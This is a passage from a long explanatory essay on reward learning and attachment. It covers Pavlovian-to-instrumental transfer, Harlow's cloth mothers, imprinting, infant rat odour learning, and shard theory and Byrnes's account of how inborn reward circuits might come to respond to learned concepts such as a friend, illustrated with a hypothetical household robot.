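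In one of the single-lever experiments, the cue and the lever were paired with the same food, so the transfer should have been specific, yet it depended on the central nucleus. *The three principles of action* suggests that pressing had become a habit because there was only one lever and the reward became available only at intervals. If a rat presses without thinking of the food, reminding it of a particular food can't guide its actions, though the cue can still make it press more vigorously. If that is right, a cue and an action can share a reward and still show only general transfer.

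The evidence from people supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In *Neural Correlates of Specific and General Pavlovian-to-Instrumental Transfer within Human Amygdalar Subregions*, Prévost, Liljeholm and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 people who had fasted for at least four hours. The volunteers learned which of three keys earned which of three snacks. They also learned which abstract patterns came before each snack and which pattern came before nothing. In the test, they pressed more for the snack that the pattern on the screen predicted. They also pressed more when a pattern predicted a snack that neither available key could earn than when it predicted nothing, so they showed both specific and general transfer.

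On average, amygdala activity did not differ between the kinds of trial, but it did vary with how much transfer people showed. People who showed more specific transfer had a larger response in the lower amygdala, where the basolateral part lies, and those who showed more general transfer had a larger response in the upper amygdala, which includes the central nucleus. When Prévost and colleagues compared the two regions directly, the upper one was more closely tied to general transfer than the lower one was (r = 0.48), but they could not show that the lower one was more closely tied to specific transfer (r = 0.24, p = 0.26). These correlations also can't show that either region is necessary for transfer, whereas studies of amygdala damage can.

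Garofalo and Robbins (2017), in *Triggering Avoidance*, found a difference in behaviour instead. Their 38 volunteers played a space-war game with a joystick that also measured grip force. Moving it left blocked one very loud noise and moving it right blocked another. The players then learned, without the joystick, that two of four background scenes came before those noises, a third came before a new noise, and the fourth came before none. In the test, the scenes appeared without any noise. A scene that predicted a blockable noise shifted movements towards the side that blocked it, without making players grip harder on that side. The scene for the new noise made them grip harder than the neutral scene did, but did not change the share of responses they made.

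So specific transfer changed which response people made and how often, and general transfer changed how vigorously they made it. These cues predicted something unpleasant, however, and the same may not hold for rewards. The specific effect was borderline in the first test (p = 0.05), though it became much clearer after the players had practised the joystick three times as long. The split between number and force can't be a general rule, because general transfer increased the number of presses in rats and in Prévost and colleagues' volunteers.

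### When the reward is no longer worth having

If the clicker energises a rat by making it expect something good, it should stop doing so once the rat is full. Laura Corbit and colleagues found this in 2007. *The three principles of action* reports that hungry rats showed both general and specific transfer, while full rats showed only specific transfer. The full rats pressed less overall, but the tone still made them press more for pellets.

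Making a rat ill after it eats a particular food doesn't stop specific transfer either. The rat refuses the food and presses less for it when no sound is playing, but a sound that predicts the food still increases its pressing. Such results suggest that specific transfer depends on which food comes to mind, and general transfer on how much the animal currently wants food.

Not every experiment fits this pattern. *The three principles of action* notes that some of Peter Holland's 2004 results can be read as showing that devaluation affects neither form. Garofalo and Robbins found no effect on either form when they took away the players' headphones so that no noise could reach them, but they did not check separately whether this had made the players stop caring about the noises.

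Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, found the opposite of the usual result. Immediately after rats had spent an hour drinking as much as they liked of one flavoured liquid, the sound for that liquid no longer increased pressing on its lever, although the sound for another liquid still increased pressing on its own lever. They found this with both levers in the cage and, in 16 other rats, with one lever at a time.

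Panayi and Killcross doubt that the liquid's loss of value explains this, since illness and general fullness also lower a food's value but leave specific transfer intact. They think an hour of the same flavour dulls the rat's response to that flavour, so the sound can no longer bring it to mind. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Two other recent experiments reported that specific transfer survived the same treatment. In both, however, the rats were already pressing less on the lever for the devalued drink before any sound came on, which makes it hard to compare how much each sound added. Panayi and Killcross had started their tests with ten minutes of unrewarded pressing to even out how much the rats pressed each lever.

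### Automatic or goal-directed?

The most common explanation of specific transfer is a chain of associations. The tone reminds the rat of pellets, which remind it of the left lever. The second link forms because, during training, each pellet the rat earned was followed by another press. The chain doesn't depend on whether the rat wants pellets, so a cue should keep its effect even when the food has lost its appeal.

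*Human appetitive Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* (Mahlberg, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2021) argues that reward cues influence people's actions through a goal-directed process. On this account, people take the cue as a sign that a certain reward is now easier to get, and they choose the action that earns it if they want it. As in Berridge and Dayan's formula for the salt-water lever, a probability is multiplied by what the reward is worth now. A cue can raise the probability but should have no effect if the reward is worth nothing.

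The first experiment in Seabrooke, Le Pelley and colleagues (2017), *Evidence of a goal-directed process in human Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, seems to favour the automatic account. People learned that one key earned crisps and another earned popcorn. The experimenters then made one food taste horrible by coating it in a paste of ground cloves and oil, and told participants they would have to eat whatever they won. Most choices went to the unspoiled food. Yet a picture of either food raised choices of that food, by about 19 percentage points for the unspoiled food and about 13 for the spoiled one. The two effects did not differ significantly.

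Seabrooke and colleagues think this comparison is unfair because people already favoured the good food before any picture appeared. If someone chooses the good food 80 per cent of the time, its picture can raise that by at most 20 percentage points, while the picture of the bad food can raise choices of the bad food by up to 80. This limit could hide a real preference for the good food's cue.

To remove the problem, Seabrooke, Hogarth and colleagues had each of two keys earn two foods, and later spoiled one food from each pair (*Goal-directed control in Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*). The 40 students then had no reason to prefer either key. A colour that predicted an unspoiled food made them press the key that earned that food more. A colour that predicted a spoiled food made no measurable difference to their key presses, and the data were about three times as likely if there was no effect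 as if there was one. The students saw only one colour at a time. Critics had objected that an earlier version of the experiment, which showed two cues at once, might prompt people to deliberate.

This is good evidence that people can take value into account. It doesn't fully explain the first experiment, because an unequal starting point can't account for why a picture of clove-coated food made anyone choose more of it. The picture may have prompted some choices automatically, perhaps partly because participants had to press one of the two keys on every trial. The kind of devaluation may matter too. In an experiment by Andreas Eder and David Dignath, spoiling a lemonade weakened transfer when people had to drink their winnings during the experiment, but not when they could take the bottles away.

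Several studies have also found transfer only in people who can say which action earns which reward, as we would expect from the goal-directed account. But human experiments tend to encourage goal-directed reasoning. For example, Prévost and colleagues hid the part of the screen where the snacks appeared and told people to assume that the snacks were still coming. Rats get no such instructions, and a rat that presses more for a food that has made it ill is hard to describe as working out which action is worthwhile. The automatic chain remains the better explanation for that result, even if people often reason about which action to take.

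### Ana comes home

Suppose the designers give the robot a second built-in reward, for clean floors, and it learns to sweep the hall while Ana is out. It also learns that pulling a cord sometimes switches on the charger. If Ana's arrival then produces specific transfer, the robot pulls the cord more but sweeps no faster than before. If her arrival produces general transfer, the robot does both more vigorously.

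If the cord were taken away, only Ana could start the charger. Like the clicker, she would then predict a reward that nothing the robot does can earn. If the robot worked like a rat, it would sweep harder whenever she walked in. It would be responding to the charge she predicts, and a badge or a bell that predicted a charge could have the same effect. Ana might mistake this response for eagerness to please her.

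Testing the robot with a full battery would help show which process was at work. General transfer should fade, as it did in the rats that had eaten their fill. Specific transfer might persist if an automatic chain produced it, and the robot would then pull the cord for electricity it didn't need. If the robot were working out which actions would benefit it, it would not pull the cord. None of these results would show that the robot cared about Ana, because a transfer experiment doesn't test whether it would do anything for her that brought it no closer to a reward of its own.

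### Building transfer into a machine

Artificial agents don't necessarily show transfer. In the common actor-critic design, the program has a critic, which estimates how good the current situation is, and an actor, which chooses what to do. A reward cue raises the critic's estimate, but the actor uses that estimate only as feedback while it learns. If the cue has never appeared while a lever was available, nothing in the basic design makes the actor press more when it does. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* that such designs miss several important transfer effects, and they add a cue's influence on choice by hand.

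Their agents are four simulated robots that search a building for a radio beacon. Two features of the building serve as cues. Doorways ("gates") tend to lead to places with a clear line to the beacon, and in some zones satellite positioning fails. Each possible move gets a score:

score = learned value of the move + cue bonus

The bonus is positive when the robot moves into a doorway from a place without a clear line to the beacon, negative when it moves into a zone without positioning, and zero otherwise. Its size depends on a separately learned value of the robot's current position. The higher a move's score, the more likely the robot is to choose it.

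The bonus affects which move the robot chooses only if it differs between moves. Suppose two moves score 1 and 0, and the robot chooses each in proportion to *e* raised to its score. It picks the first 73 per cent of the time. Adding 2 to both scores leaves this at 73 per cent, because the extra factor cancels out, while adding 2 only to the second move's score cuts it to 27 per cent. A cue that energised every move equally would therefore not change the robot's choices. To show general transfer, the robot would need to be able to act faster or harder, or to have the option of doing nothing, which the cue did not boost.

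Shan and colleagues trained several versions for 1,200 missions each and averaged the results over 40 simulations. The version that combined the cue bonus with planning learned fastest and was searching efficiently after about 200 missions. Planners without the bonus still found the beacon, but they passed close to the zone that had no positioning, while planners with the bonus stayed well away from it.

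The bonus helped, but the designers had picked cues that were in fact useful. They also fixed the rewards for the cues in advance (+8 for a doorway and −8 for a bad zone, compared with 100 for finding the beacon) and assumed that the robots had already learned what each cue predicted. The robots met the doorways while they were learning to move around, so this is not transfer in the strict sense, where the animal learns the action with the cue absent. A robot that favours moves into a doorway is more like a rat approaching a lever than a rat pressing a lever harder because of a tone.

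A machine's failure to show transfer is therefore weak evidence about what it values. A robot with an ordinary learning algorithm might follow Ana from room to room and learn new ways to summon her, yet sweep no faster when she comes in.

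## Do young animals become attached to caretakers because they are fed?

For the first half of the twentieth century, most psychologists explained a baby's love for its mother much as one might explain the robot's interest in Ana. A baby is born with a few needs, such as hunger and thirst. Its mother is there whenever these needs are relieved, so she becomes a secondary reinforcer. In *Attachment and loss*, the British psychiatrist John Bowlby (1969) traced this theory of *secondary drive* to two schools that agreed on little else. Clark Hull, a learning theorist, derived all other motives from a handful of primary drives. Freud thought that love begins with the satisfied need for food. Bowlby complained that both had started from an assumption rather than observation, and that the theory had come to seem self-evident because it had no rival.

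Bowlby used *attachment* to mean a tie to a particular individual that shows in behaviour. An attached child stays near its mother, protests when she leaves, greets her when she returns and runs to her when frightened. Attachment differs from dependence. A newborn depends completely on its mother but isn't yet attached to her. A two-year-old in the care of strangers may still be strongly attached to his mother, even though she no longer feeds him.

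Experimenters found exceptions to three predictions of the secondary-drive theory: that infants become attached to whoever feeds them, that they become attached to no one else, and that punishment weakens the attachment.

### Wire mothers and cloth mothers

The American psychologist Harry Harlow noticed that the infant monkeys he was raising on bottles clung to the gauze nappies on the cage floor and threw tantrums when staff changed the nappies (*The Nature of Love*, 1958). He therefore built two kinds of artificial mother, one from a block of wood covered with sponge rubber and terry cloth and the other from bare wire mesh. Both were warm and could hold a bottle. Eight newborn monkeys each had one of each kind attached to their cage. Four got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire mother.

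Bowlby reports that both groups spent an average of fifteen hours a day clinging to the cloth mother, and that no infant spent more than an hour or two a day on the wire one. Some of the infants that fed from the wire mother leaned across to suck while holding on to the cloth mother. Over the 165 days of the experiment, the infants fed by the wire mother took less and less interest in her, although they had more and more opportunity to learn that she had the milk.

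Hours of clinging are weak evidence of attachment, since a monkey may lie on a towel for most of the day because it is comfortable. Harlow's other tests are more informative. In one, described in *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959), he frightened the infants with a mechanical teddy bear that marched forward beating a drum. They overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them.

He also put four of the infants in a strange room for three minutes, twice a week for eight weeks. When the cloth mother was there, they clutched it, explored, and returned to it between excursions. When it was absent, they often froze, rocked or screamed, and their distress scores were twice as high. The room always contained a cloth nappy, which the frightened infants grabbed, but it never calmed them, so they evidently wanted something more specific than soft cloth.

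Harlow tested whether the infants would work to see their artificial mothers by putting each infant in a dim box with a door it could open to look out. The first four infants opened the door about as often to see the cloth mother as to see another infant monkey, but no more often for the wire mother than for an empty box. Which mother had fed them made no difference. Harlow then took the artificial mothers away, and for the next six months the infants still opened the door more often for the cloth mother.

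Harlow thought that such persistence ruled out conditioning, because secondary reinforcers lose their power fairly quickly once the reward stops. But Zimmerman's thirsty rats kept working for a buzzer through many sessions without water. Many of Harlow's later tests also let the monkeys climb onto the cloth mother again, which gave them more of the comfort that may have made her valuable. Harlow himself suggested that occasional contact could maintain the attachment. He ran a better test by covering her with a clear plastic box, so that the infants could see her but not touch her. After some initial frustration, they were still much calmer than when she was absent.

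### Attachment without feeding

Human infants also become attached to people who don't feed them. In the early 1960s, Rudolph Schaffer and Peggy Emerson followed 60 babies in Glasgow, visiting them at home every month for about a year. They identified the people whose departure the babies protested most. According to Bowlby, a fifth of these main attachment figures took no part in the babies' physical care. The best predictors of attachment were how quickly a person responded to the baby and how intensely they interacted with it. tutor2u's *Stages of Attachment Identified by Schaffer* (2021) adds that these mattered more than how much time the person spent with the baby.

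This evidence does not rule out feeding as the cause of attachment. Somebody had fed all of these babies, and a baby that had learned to like the person who fed it might then have come to like other people who resembled that person. Animal experiments can test this explanation because the experimenter can control who feeds the infant. Brodbeck reported in 1954 that feeding did not influence how puppies responded to people. *Attachment behavior of adult dogs living in rescue centers* (Gacsi, Topal and colleagues, 2001) cites this finding as a sign that dogs respond to humans innately.

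Bowlby describes an experiment in which Fisher isolated puppies from the age of three weeks and had a machine feed them. Each day he let them out briefly while a man walked about, and all of them followed the man. Fisher punished some of the puppies whenever they tried to follow, so their only contact with a human was painful. After several weeks he stopped punishing them, and they soon stopped running away. They then spent more time with the man than did puppies that had always been petted and treated kindly.

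Lambs can become attached to even less suitable companions. Robert Cairns kept one lamb alone for nine weeks beside a running television. When he separated them, the lamb immediately looked for the television and went up to it. Other lambs shared a cage with a dog that bit and mauled them, and they also searched for the dog when it was gone.

*Alleviation of separation distress in 3 breeds of young dogs* (1977) reports another experiment, which compared ways of comforting 24 puppies between four and eight weeks old when they were alone. Human contact was the most effective way to stop them crying, followed by contact with another dog, then toys, then food. This shows that the comfort a puppy gets from a person doesn't come only from associating that person with food. It doesn't show that food would be unimportant to a calm puppy, because a frightened animal may have little appetite.

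### Does contact comfort refute conditioning?

These experiments refute the idea that food is the source of attachment, but Harlow's results are compatible with conditioning if contact is itself a primary reward. In that case, the infant innately finds softness rewarding, and the cloth mother becomes valuable because it predicts softness.

The infants that Harlow raised without any artificial mother fit this explanation. When he first tested them, the cloth mother did not calm them and, if anything, upset them slightly more. When they were 250 days old, he put a cloth mother and a wire mother in their cages. The infants screamed and kept away for 12 to 48 hours, but within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother. After two months, its presence halved their distress in the strange room. So the sight of the cloth mother was not innately reassuring, and the infants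 had to learn what it was like to hold.

A wire mother that gave milk was no more interesting to the infants than an empty box. This is harder to explain, because it predicted a primary reward and so should have gained some value. The most likely reason is that the infants could drink whenever they liked and were seldom hungry. The earlier experiments with full rats showed that a cue for food can become much less attractive once the animal has eaten. Bowlby mentions a baby baboon that grabbed wildly for its bottle when hungry. At other times it treated the bottle like any other object of that size, but still sought out its human foster mother.

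Food did have a small effect when Harlow made both mothers out of cloth. At forty days old, infants spent about eleven hours a day on a green mother that fed them and eight on a tan one that did not. By four months they treated the two alike.

If defenders of conditioning add a new primary reward every time an animal becomes attached to something, nothing could contradict their theory. They need separate evidence that the supposed reward reinforces behavior. Such evidence exists for some social rewards. Bowlby cites an experiment in which babies as young as two weeks learned a response when the only reward was an adult popping up to play peek-a-boo.

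John Marr (1961), in *Varying Stimulation and Imprinting in Dogs*, tested whether rewards like these could make puppies attached to an arbitrary object. He put 30 three-week-old puppies in a box for three minutes, three times a day, for a week. Some faced a white circle while he rubbed them, others while he rocked them, and others while a light flashed on the circle. One comparison group was in the box with the circle but received no stimulation, and another was in the box without the circle.

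At four weeks old, the puppies that had received any of the three kinds of stimulation stayed near the circle. Those that had only spent 63 minutes near it, without stimulation, did not. Pairing the circle with stimulation had made it attractive, much as the theory of secondary drive predicts, but without food. The flashing light worked even though the puppies that received it were about as upset during training as those left alone. Marr measured only time spent near the circle, so it isn't clear whether the puppies would have learned a new action to reach it.

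A newer version of the learning theory holds that caretakers provide many rewards besides food. A human newborn can't keep its own body in balance, so someone else has to supply its energy, keep it warm and calm it down. Even singing and touch can change its heart rate. If reward is whatever brings the body back towards balance, as Keramati and Gutkin proposed, a caretaker accompanies rewards all day long. On this theory, the baby is born with no special interest in people. It learns that a particular combination of face, voice and smell comes with relief, and the rest of its social life develops from this.

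This theory fits Harlow's findings with monkeys much better than the old one did. It can also explain many of the Glasgow babies' attachments, because a father who never gives a bottle may still be very good at soothing. Its defenders point out that the brain networks adults use for social life are largely undeveloped in newborns. They also cite rats born to inattentive mothers but raised by attentive ones, which become attentive mothers themselves.

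Both findings show that experience shapes social behaviour, but neither shows that infants start without any social preferences. A newborn could lack the adult networks and still have a crude detector for faces. Cairns's lamb is also hard to explain by feeding, warmth or licking, since a television provides none of them. Its sound and movement may have kept the lamb calm, but that would require an inborn tendency to find such things calming. Bowlby agreed with the learning theorists of the 1960s that social rewards could strengthen an infant's social behaviour, but thought they had neglected the inborn biases that make some events rewarding.

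### Chicks, hens and red boxes

Inborn biases are easiest to study in birds that can walk soon after hatching. In 1935 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz described how ducklings and goslings follow the first moving thing they see, whether their mother, a man, a balloon or a cardboard box. After following it for a while, they prefer it to everything else. This process, called *imprinting*, does not require food. In *Imprinting*, the psychologist Julian Jaynes found that the response appeared within a few minutes of exposure and improved over four days. Some objects elicited following better than others from the start, and the birds followed unfamiliar objects less well than the one they knew.

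In the 1980s Mark Johnson, Gabriel Horn and their colleagues at Cambridge showed that two separate processes produce this pattern. They hatched chicks in the dark, then showed each one a lit, rotating object, either a stuffed hen or a red box. Later they let each chick run towards either object. Two hours after training, chicks tended to favour whichever object they had seen. A day later, preferences had shifted towards the hen, even in chicks trained with the box and in chicks that had seen neither object.

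Johnson and Horn then rearranged pieces of stuffed hens to find out what the chicks were responding to. The chicks preferred an intact hen to a jumbled one, but they accepted a jumbled body as long as the head and neck were in order. They also accepted the head of a duck or even a polecat. The chicks had an inborn preference for a rough pattern that fits most animals. They learned the look of a particular object separately, using a part of the forebrain that the inborn preference doesn't need. Damage to that region removed a learned preference for the box but left the general preference for the hen.

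A chick's inborn preference for heads and necks doesn't distinguish one hen from another, and through learning alone the chick could become attached to almost anything. But together the two processes usually lead a chick to its own mother, because the preference keeps it looking at a hen while it learns what that hen looks like.

The correction works only if a hen appears in time. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an object's pull is its learned value plus an inborn bonus of 0.3 if it has a head and neck. After a chick spends a short time with a box, the box might have a learned value of 0.2. When a hen appears, her pull is 0.3, so the chick goes to her and starts to learn about her. If the chick had spent long enough with the box for the box's learned value to reach 0.8, it would stay there and learn little about the hen. If no hen ever came, the chick would remain attached to the box.

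In 1991 John Morton and Johnson proposed that human infants recognise faces in much the same way. Newborns only minutes old turn their heads further to follow a simple face-like pattern than to follow the same features scrambled. Morton and Johnson argued that this tendency keeps faces in view while a slower process learns to tell people apart. If so, babies start with a very crude social preference.

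### Rat pups that approach the smell of a shock

Punishment strengthened attachment in Fisher's puppies, and Harlow found something similar when he fitted a cloth mother with nozzles that blasted the infant with compressed air. The infants learned that a buzzer came before each blast, and when they heard it they clung more tightly, so the air hit them in the face and belly. Bowlby's explanation was that anything alarming makes a young animal seek its caretaker, even when the caretaker caused the alarm. He thought attachment evolved to protect against predators, and an infant that stopped to work out who had frightened it might not survive.

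In very young rats, pain can create an attraction to a new smell. Rat pups are born blind and deaf and find their mother by smell. Regina Sullivan and her colleagues gave pups a mild electric shock while presenting a new odour, such as peppermint. Older rats learn to avoid such an odour after a few pairings, but pups in about the first nine days of life learn to approach it, although they plainly react to the shock. This makes sense because the mother treads on her pups and drags them about, and a pup that learned to avoid her smell would starve.

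From about the tenth day, a pup that is alone when it receives the shocks learns to avoid the odour. But Stephanie Moriceau and Sullivan found in 2006 that a twelve-day-old pup still learns to approach the odour if its mother is present. Her presence keeps the pup's level of corticosterone low, and the amygdala needs this stress hormone for fear learning. When the experimenters put corticosterone into the amygdala, pups learned to avoid the odour even with their mother beside them. Eight-day-old pups, which would normally learn to approach the odour, also learned to avoid it when they received the hormone. After about two weeks of age, pups no longer learn to approach the odour when their mother is present.

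The Rescorla-Wagner rule can describe each of these lessons, but it can't predict which one a pup will learn. The odour and the shock are the same at both ages, but the pup's brain treats the shock as something to approach at one age and something to avoid at the other. In the equation, this changes the sign of λ. A learner's design can therefore determine when an event counts as good, as well as which events do. The pups' attraction also suggests caution in judging a caretaker by how eagerly the young seek them out, since abuse may produce the same behaviour.

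### Why attachment usually finds the mother

Young animals fairly easily become attached to something other than a parent in a laboratory, but in nature they nearly always become attached to a parent. Four features of the young animal and its surroundings make this likely: inborn detectors, several cues that point to the same individual, rewards that come from the caretaker's own body, and a limited period of learning.

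A detector for heads and necks, or for faces, excludes most of the objects present at feeding time. If the robot had one, it would initially favour Ana over her badge and the socket. It would also favour her neighbour or a portrait in the hall just as much, so the detector would narrow the choice but not single out Ana.

The other cues can narrow it further. A mother has a face, a smell, a voice and a way of moving, and few other things share them all. Suppose an infant's learned value of 1 is spread equally over five cues, one of which is the scarf its mother wears. A stranger in the scarf is then worth 0.2, while the mother without it is still worth 0.8. In the earlier example, the badge had three quarters of the value, so a neighbour wearing it would have attracted the robot more than Ana without it. Several cues protect the infant from this mistake only if none is so noticeable that it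 overshadows the rest.

An infant monkey in the wild gets warmth, milk and contact from its mother's body, so it can't have them when she is away. Other things present at the time, such as a particular branch, will often be there without the reward and lose value. Harlow had to build machines to separate milk from contact. The robot's reward, by contrast, comes from a wall socket, and it needs Ana only to plug in the cable. Even an infant whose rewards all come from its mother may want her only for what her body provides. A monkey that runs to a cloth mother is looking for its own comfort, and none of these experiments tested whether it would do anything for her benefit.

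### A limited period of learning

Young animals learn attachments most easily in a *sensitive period* early in life. In *Critical period in the social development of dogs* (1961), puppies lived with their mothers in fenced fields from two weeks of age. Experimenters brought them indoors at different ages, played with them for a week and put them back. After five weeks of age, the puppies increasingly tended to avoid people. Puppies that had no such contact before fourteen weeks became too fearful ever to form a normal relationship with a person.

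Bowlby describes what appears to be the same research in more detail. Puppies that first met a quiet, seated man at three or five weeks old went up to him at once. Those that first met him at seven weeks kept away for two days, and those that first met him at nine weeks kept away for three. None of the puppies that first met him at fourteen weeks approached him all week.

The period seems to end largely because strange things become frightening, and less because the animal can no longer form an attachment. In later experiments, puppies isolated until fifteen weeks received a mild dose of chlorpromazine, a sedative, before meeting people. They were less afraid than puppies not given the drug and began to form attachments. Harlow's late-adopted monkeys also got over their terror of the cloth mother, though they spent only about half as much time on her as monkeys raised with her from birth.

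The length of the period varies with breeding. *What did domestication do to dogs* (Udell, Dorey and Wynne, 2010) puts it at about sixteen weeks in dogs and three in wolves. In foxes on an experimental farm, it ended at about 45 days in ordinary animals but lasted more than three months in a domesticated line. Udell and colleagues argue that this variation could explain much of why dogs and wolves respond differently to people. Even when researchers raise a dog and a wolf identically, the dog gets far more human company during its period. Udell and colleagues also think that ordinary conditioning plays a large part in what dogs learn about people afterwards, including which gestures lead to food.

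A short learning period protects the infant's bond with its mother, because the infant is already wary of other animals by the time it can wander off and meet them. In birds, the preference isn't as permanent as Lorenz first thought. A review that Marr discusses found that it weakens if the bird is kept away from the object, and that the learning period has no sharp end.

A learner that soon becomes wary of new things can also hold on to an early mistake. The first infant that Harlow raised with an artificial mother was born a month early, before the mother's face was ready, so for 180 days the mother's head was a plain wooden ball. Harlow then gave the infant two cloth mothers with painted faces. It turned both heads around so that it saw only the smooth backs, and did so again each time he turned them forward. Later it began pulling the heads off and rolling them into its cage.

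## How can a simple built-in reward lead to caring about people and things?

A chick hatches with a preference for heads and necks, and that is usually enough to lead it to its mother. People come to care about far more specific things, such as whether an old friend is happy in a new job. Genes can help wire up detectors for sugar and for a rough face-like pattern, because signals from the tongue and the eye arrive at predictable places in the brain. But each brain builds the concept "my friend" from experience, and the cells that come to represent it carry no label that an inborn circuit could detect.

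In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes describes the symbol grounding problem, which is how concepts learned during a lifetime can trigger inborn reactions. In his example, an acquaintance named Rita says something about politics that seems to imply he is stupid. In his brain, the insult is only a pattern of activity among cells that learned about Rita, politics and grammar during his lifetime. Because the insult hurts, that pattern must somehow reach the inborn circuits that make an insult unpleasant.

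Genes may have indirect ways to connect an inborn circuit to a learned concept. The circuit could hold a few crude examples of, say, a tree, and connect to whichever cells respond most when something similar is in view. Engineers can use a technique called gradient routing to make an artificial network store chosen kinds of learning in a chosen part of the network, and brain development could conceivably do something similar. But perhaps people can come to care about their friends without any inborn circuit that finds the concept of a friend.

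### Wanting the juice and not the reward

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an explanation in 2022, called shard theory. It starts with a baby whose brain has an inborn reward for sugar. One day the baby happens to grab a juice pouch and drink. The reward strengthens the brain activity that came just before it, including something like "pouch in front of me, so reach". Another day the pouch is behind the baby, who turns round and gets the juice, so the reward strengthens turning round too. Meanwhile the baby is learning to predict what it will see and where things are. Rewards can then strengthen more elaborate thoughts, such as remembering that the juice is in the kitchen and deciding to crawl there.

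To work, these thoughts had to track juice but not the reward signal, which the baby can't see and has no concept of. Pope and Turner conclude that the child comes to want juice, and they call this bundle of tendencies a *shard*. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was working, applies the idea to friendship. A friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. The genes then only need to supply a reward for something like a smile, and the concept of the friend comes from the person's own thoughts.

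The child may later learn that reward signals exist. On this theory, the child will then use its existing values to judge any plan to stimulate those signals directly, and a plan that involves neither juice nor friends will have little appeal. People do sometimes turn down rewards because of their learned values. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drug would produce a large reward.

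The mice that pressed a lever for laser pulses are harder to explain. Shard theory might lead us to expect them to become attached to pressing, but they wanted only the stimulation. Perhaps they could feel the stimulation and learned to seek it like any other event. If so, an animal with no concept of reward can still pursue something very close to the reward signal, at least when nothing else accompanies that signal.

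### Three premises about the brain

Shard theory assumes that the brain learns by reinforcement, that it learns to predict its own inputs, and that most of its circuits start out more or less random. The evidence for reinforcement is strong, and includes the rats that worked for a cue paired only with dopamine activity. But that experiment measured how the rats acted toward a cue. Shard theory also requires rewards to strengthen thoughts and plans, which is a reasonable extension but a bigger claim.

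Animals also learn to predict events without any reward, as the preconditioned rats did. The claim about random circuits is the least certain, because newborns turn to follow face-like patterns within minutes of birth, and many abilities develop in roughly the same part of the brain in most people. But Pope and Turner's argument still works as long as people have to learn concepts such as "my friend", which is hard to deny.

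### Juice, pouch or parent?

Even if all three premises are true, the child might not end up wanting juice. The pouch was there each time, a parent usually handed it over, and the sweet taste came immediately before the reward. The reward could have strengthened thoughts about any of these. Shard theory has no rule of its own for choosing among them, so the outcome depends on competition between cues, as it does with Ana and her badge.

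Everyday life often separates juice from the things that accompany it. Pouches are sometimes empty, juice also comes in cups, and parents are around all day without any juice, so the pouch and the parent come to predict sugar less reliably than the juice does. The taste is harder to separate from the juice because juice is always sweet, so a child who wants juice and a child who wants sweetness will behave alike until someone offers them sugar water.

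The friendship example has the same gap. A person whose jokes have often made a friend smile could come to value the friend, company in general, or being funny. Someone who valued only being funny might tell the friend jokes for years without caring about him. Shard theory explains how a learner can come to value something outside its own head, but it doesn't explain why the learner would value the friend in particular.

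### If people learn their values, why are values heritable?

In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues pooled 2,748 publications on twins, covering 17,804 traits. On average, genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation between people. The figure for political values is around 40 per cent. The home people grew up in usually explained little. This is a problem for a theory in which childhood rewards shape values. Parents control many of those rewards, so children who share a home should resemble each other more than their genes alone would predict.

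Shard theory can explain fairly well how learned values could be heritable. Heritability measures how much genetic differences explain differences between people, not how a trait develops. Mathematical ability is heritable, though presumably no gene encodes algebra. Genes might make one child more sensitive to smiles and another more easily frightened, and the same learning process would then give them different values.

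A reader replying to *The heritability of human values*, an essay that makes this objection, roughly estimated how much genes could specify. The inborn reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of code to describe, while everything an adult likes might take millions or billions. People have only about 25,000 genes but around 100 trillion connections between brain cells. These figures make it unlikely that genes specify adult values one by one, though they don't settle the matter, because a short program can produce complicated results.

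Another objection in the essay is that if genes couldn't specify a concept because it doesn't exist yet, they couldn't specify a spine either. But genes help lay out the place where a spine grows, whereas the cells that represent a friend depend on whom a person happens to meet.

The finding that shared homes have little effect on values is harder for the theory to explain. Pope and Turner could correctly reply that siblings have different friends and experiences even in the same house, but the theory would still have to explain why the experiences they share have so little effect. The twin evidence indicates that inborn differences play a large role in values, but it doesn't show that genes can specify particular concepts.

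### Values that change without a new reward

Critics also complain that shard theory describes how values build up from rewards but neglects how deliberate thought changes them. People make themselves pay attention to a dull lecture, and they adopt ideals from books and conversation. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and then wants it less, without having received any reward or punishment in between.

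Shard theory can probably explain the doughnut example. The person already wants to stay slim, and the label makes that value affect the choice. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for and against plans, so the theory allows for planning. It is less clear that every ideal people adopt by reasoning comes from an earlier value.

The salt-hungry rats are a bigger problem because past reward could not have created their sudden attraction to the lever. Byrnes therefore explained it as an inborn response to a learned prediction. If inborn circuits can use learned predictions about salt, they might also be able to use learned predictions about people.

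### How an inborn circuit could respond to a friend

Byrnes builds his account of human kindness on this possibility. He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has largely inborn wiring and issues the rewards. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024, revised May 2026) describes how the steering part could come to respond to a friend even though it contains no concept of a friend.

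The process starts with inborn detectors, which are circuits in the brainstem that react to simple patterns, such as something small and dark that scuttles. A spider detector will mistakenly fire at a centipede and miss a spider that sits still. Byrnes argues that nearly all animals also have detectors for their own species, because they treat one another differently from everything else. In people, these would respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. He proposes that they all switch on a single signal in the steering part, which means roughly "I am thinking of a person".

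The next component is a set of learned predictors, which Byrnes places mostly in and around the amygdala. Each predictor receives activity from the cortex and predicts one particular reaction of the steering part, such as a racing heart. When the reaction occurs, the predictor is updated, much as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. After some encounters with spiders, the predictor responds to the word "spider" or to a web in the corner, and its output can set off the reaction even when no spider is visible. Similarly, merely thinking of a friend who lives abroad can turn on the signal for a person.

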